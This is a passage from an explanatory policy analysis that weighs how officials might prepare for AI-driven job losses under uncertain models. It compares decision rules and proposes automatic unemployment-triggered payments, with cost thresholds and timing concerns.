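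This method depends heavily on which models people include. Suppose someone adds a third model, in which the new system discourages so much investment that it costs $1 trillion. The worst outcome of preparing would then be far worse than that of waiting, so officials would choose to wait, however implausible the third model is. They can avoid this only by excluding models they find too unlikely, which means judging probabilities after all. They should also vary the payoffs, because those come from the same untested models. If preparation would save $100 billion instead of $400 billion in the extreme case, the threshold rises from 4.8 to 17 percent.

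A policy that responds to evidence may be better. Suppose the government passes a law that starts payments automatically if office unemployment rises above 6 percent. Keeping the system ready costs $2 billion if the modest model is right, and the total loss is $150 billion if the extreme model is right. Both officials would choose this law because, on average, it does better than waiting if the extreme model has more than about a 0.6 percent chance of being right, and better than full preparation if that chance is below about 26 percent.

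An ordinary recession could also trigger the payments, and Axios notes that unrelated shocks could hide the early signs of AI's effects. A false alarm would not waste all the money, because payments during a recession would still reach people who had lost their jobs. Starting too late would be worse. In the extreme case, nearly all the damage to employment comes in the two years after 2027, so a government that needs three years to set up the payments cannot wait for unemployment to rise.
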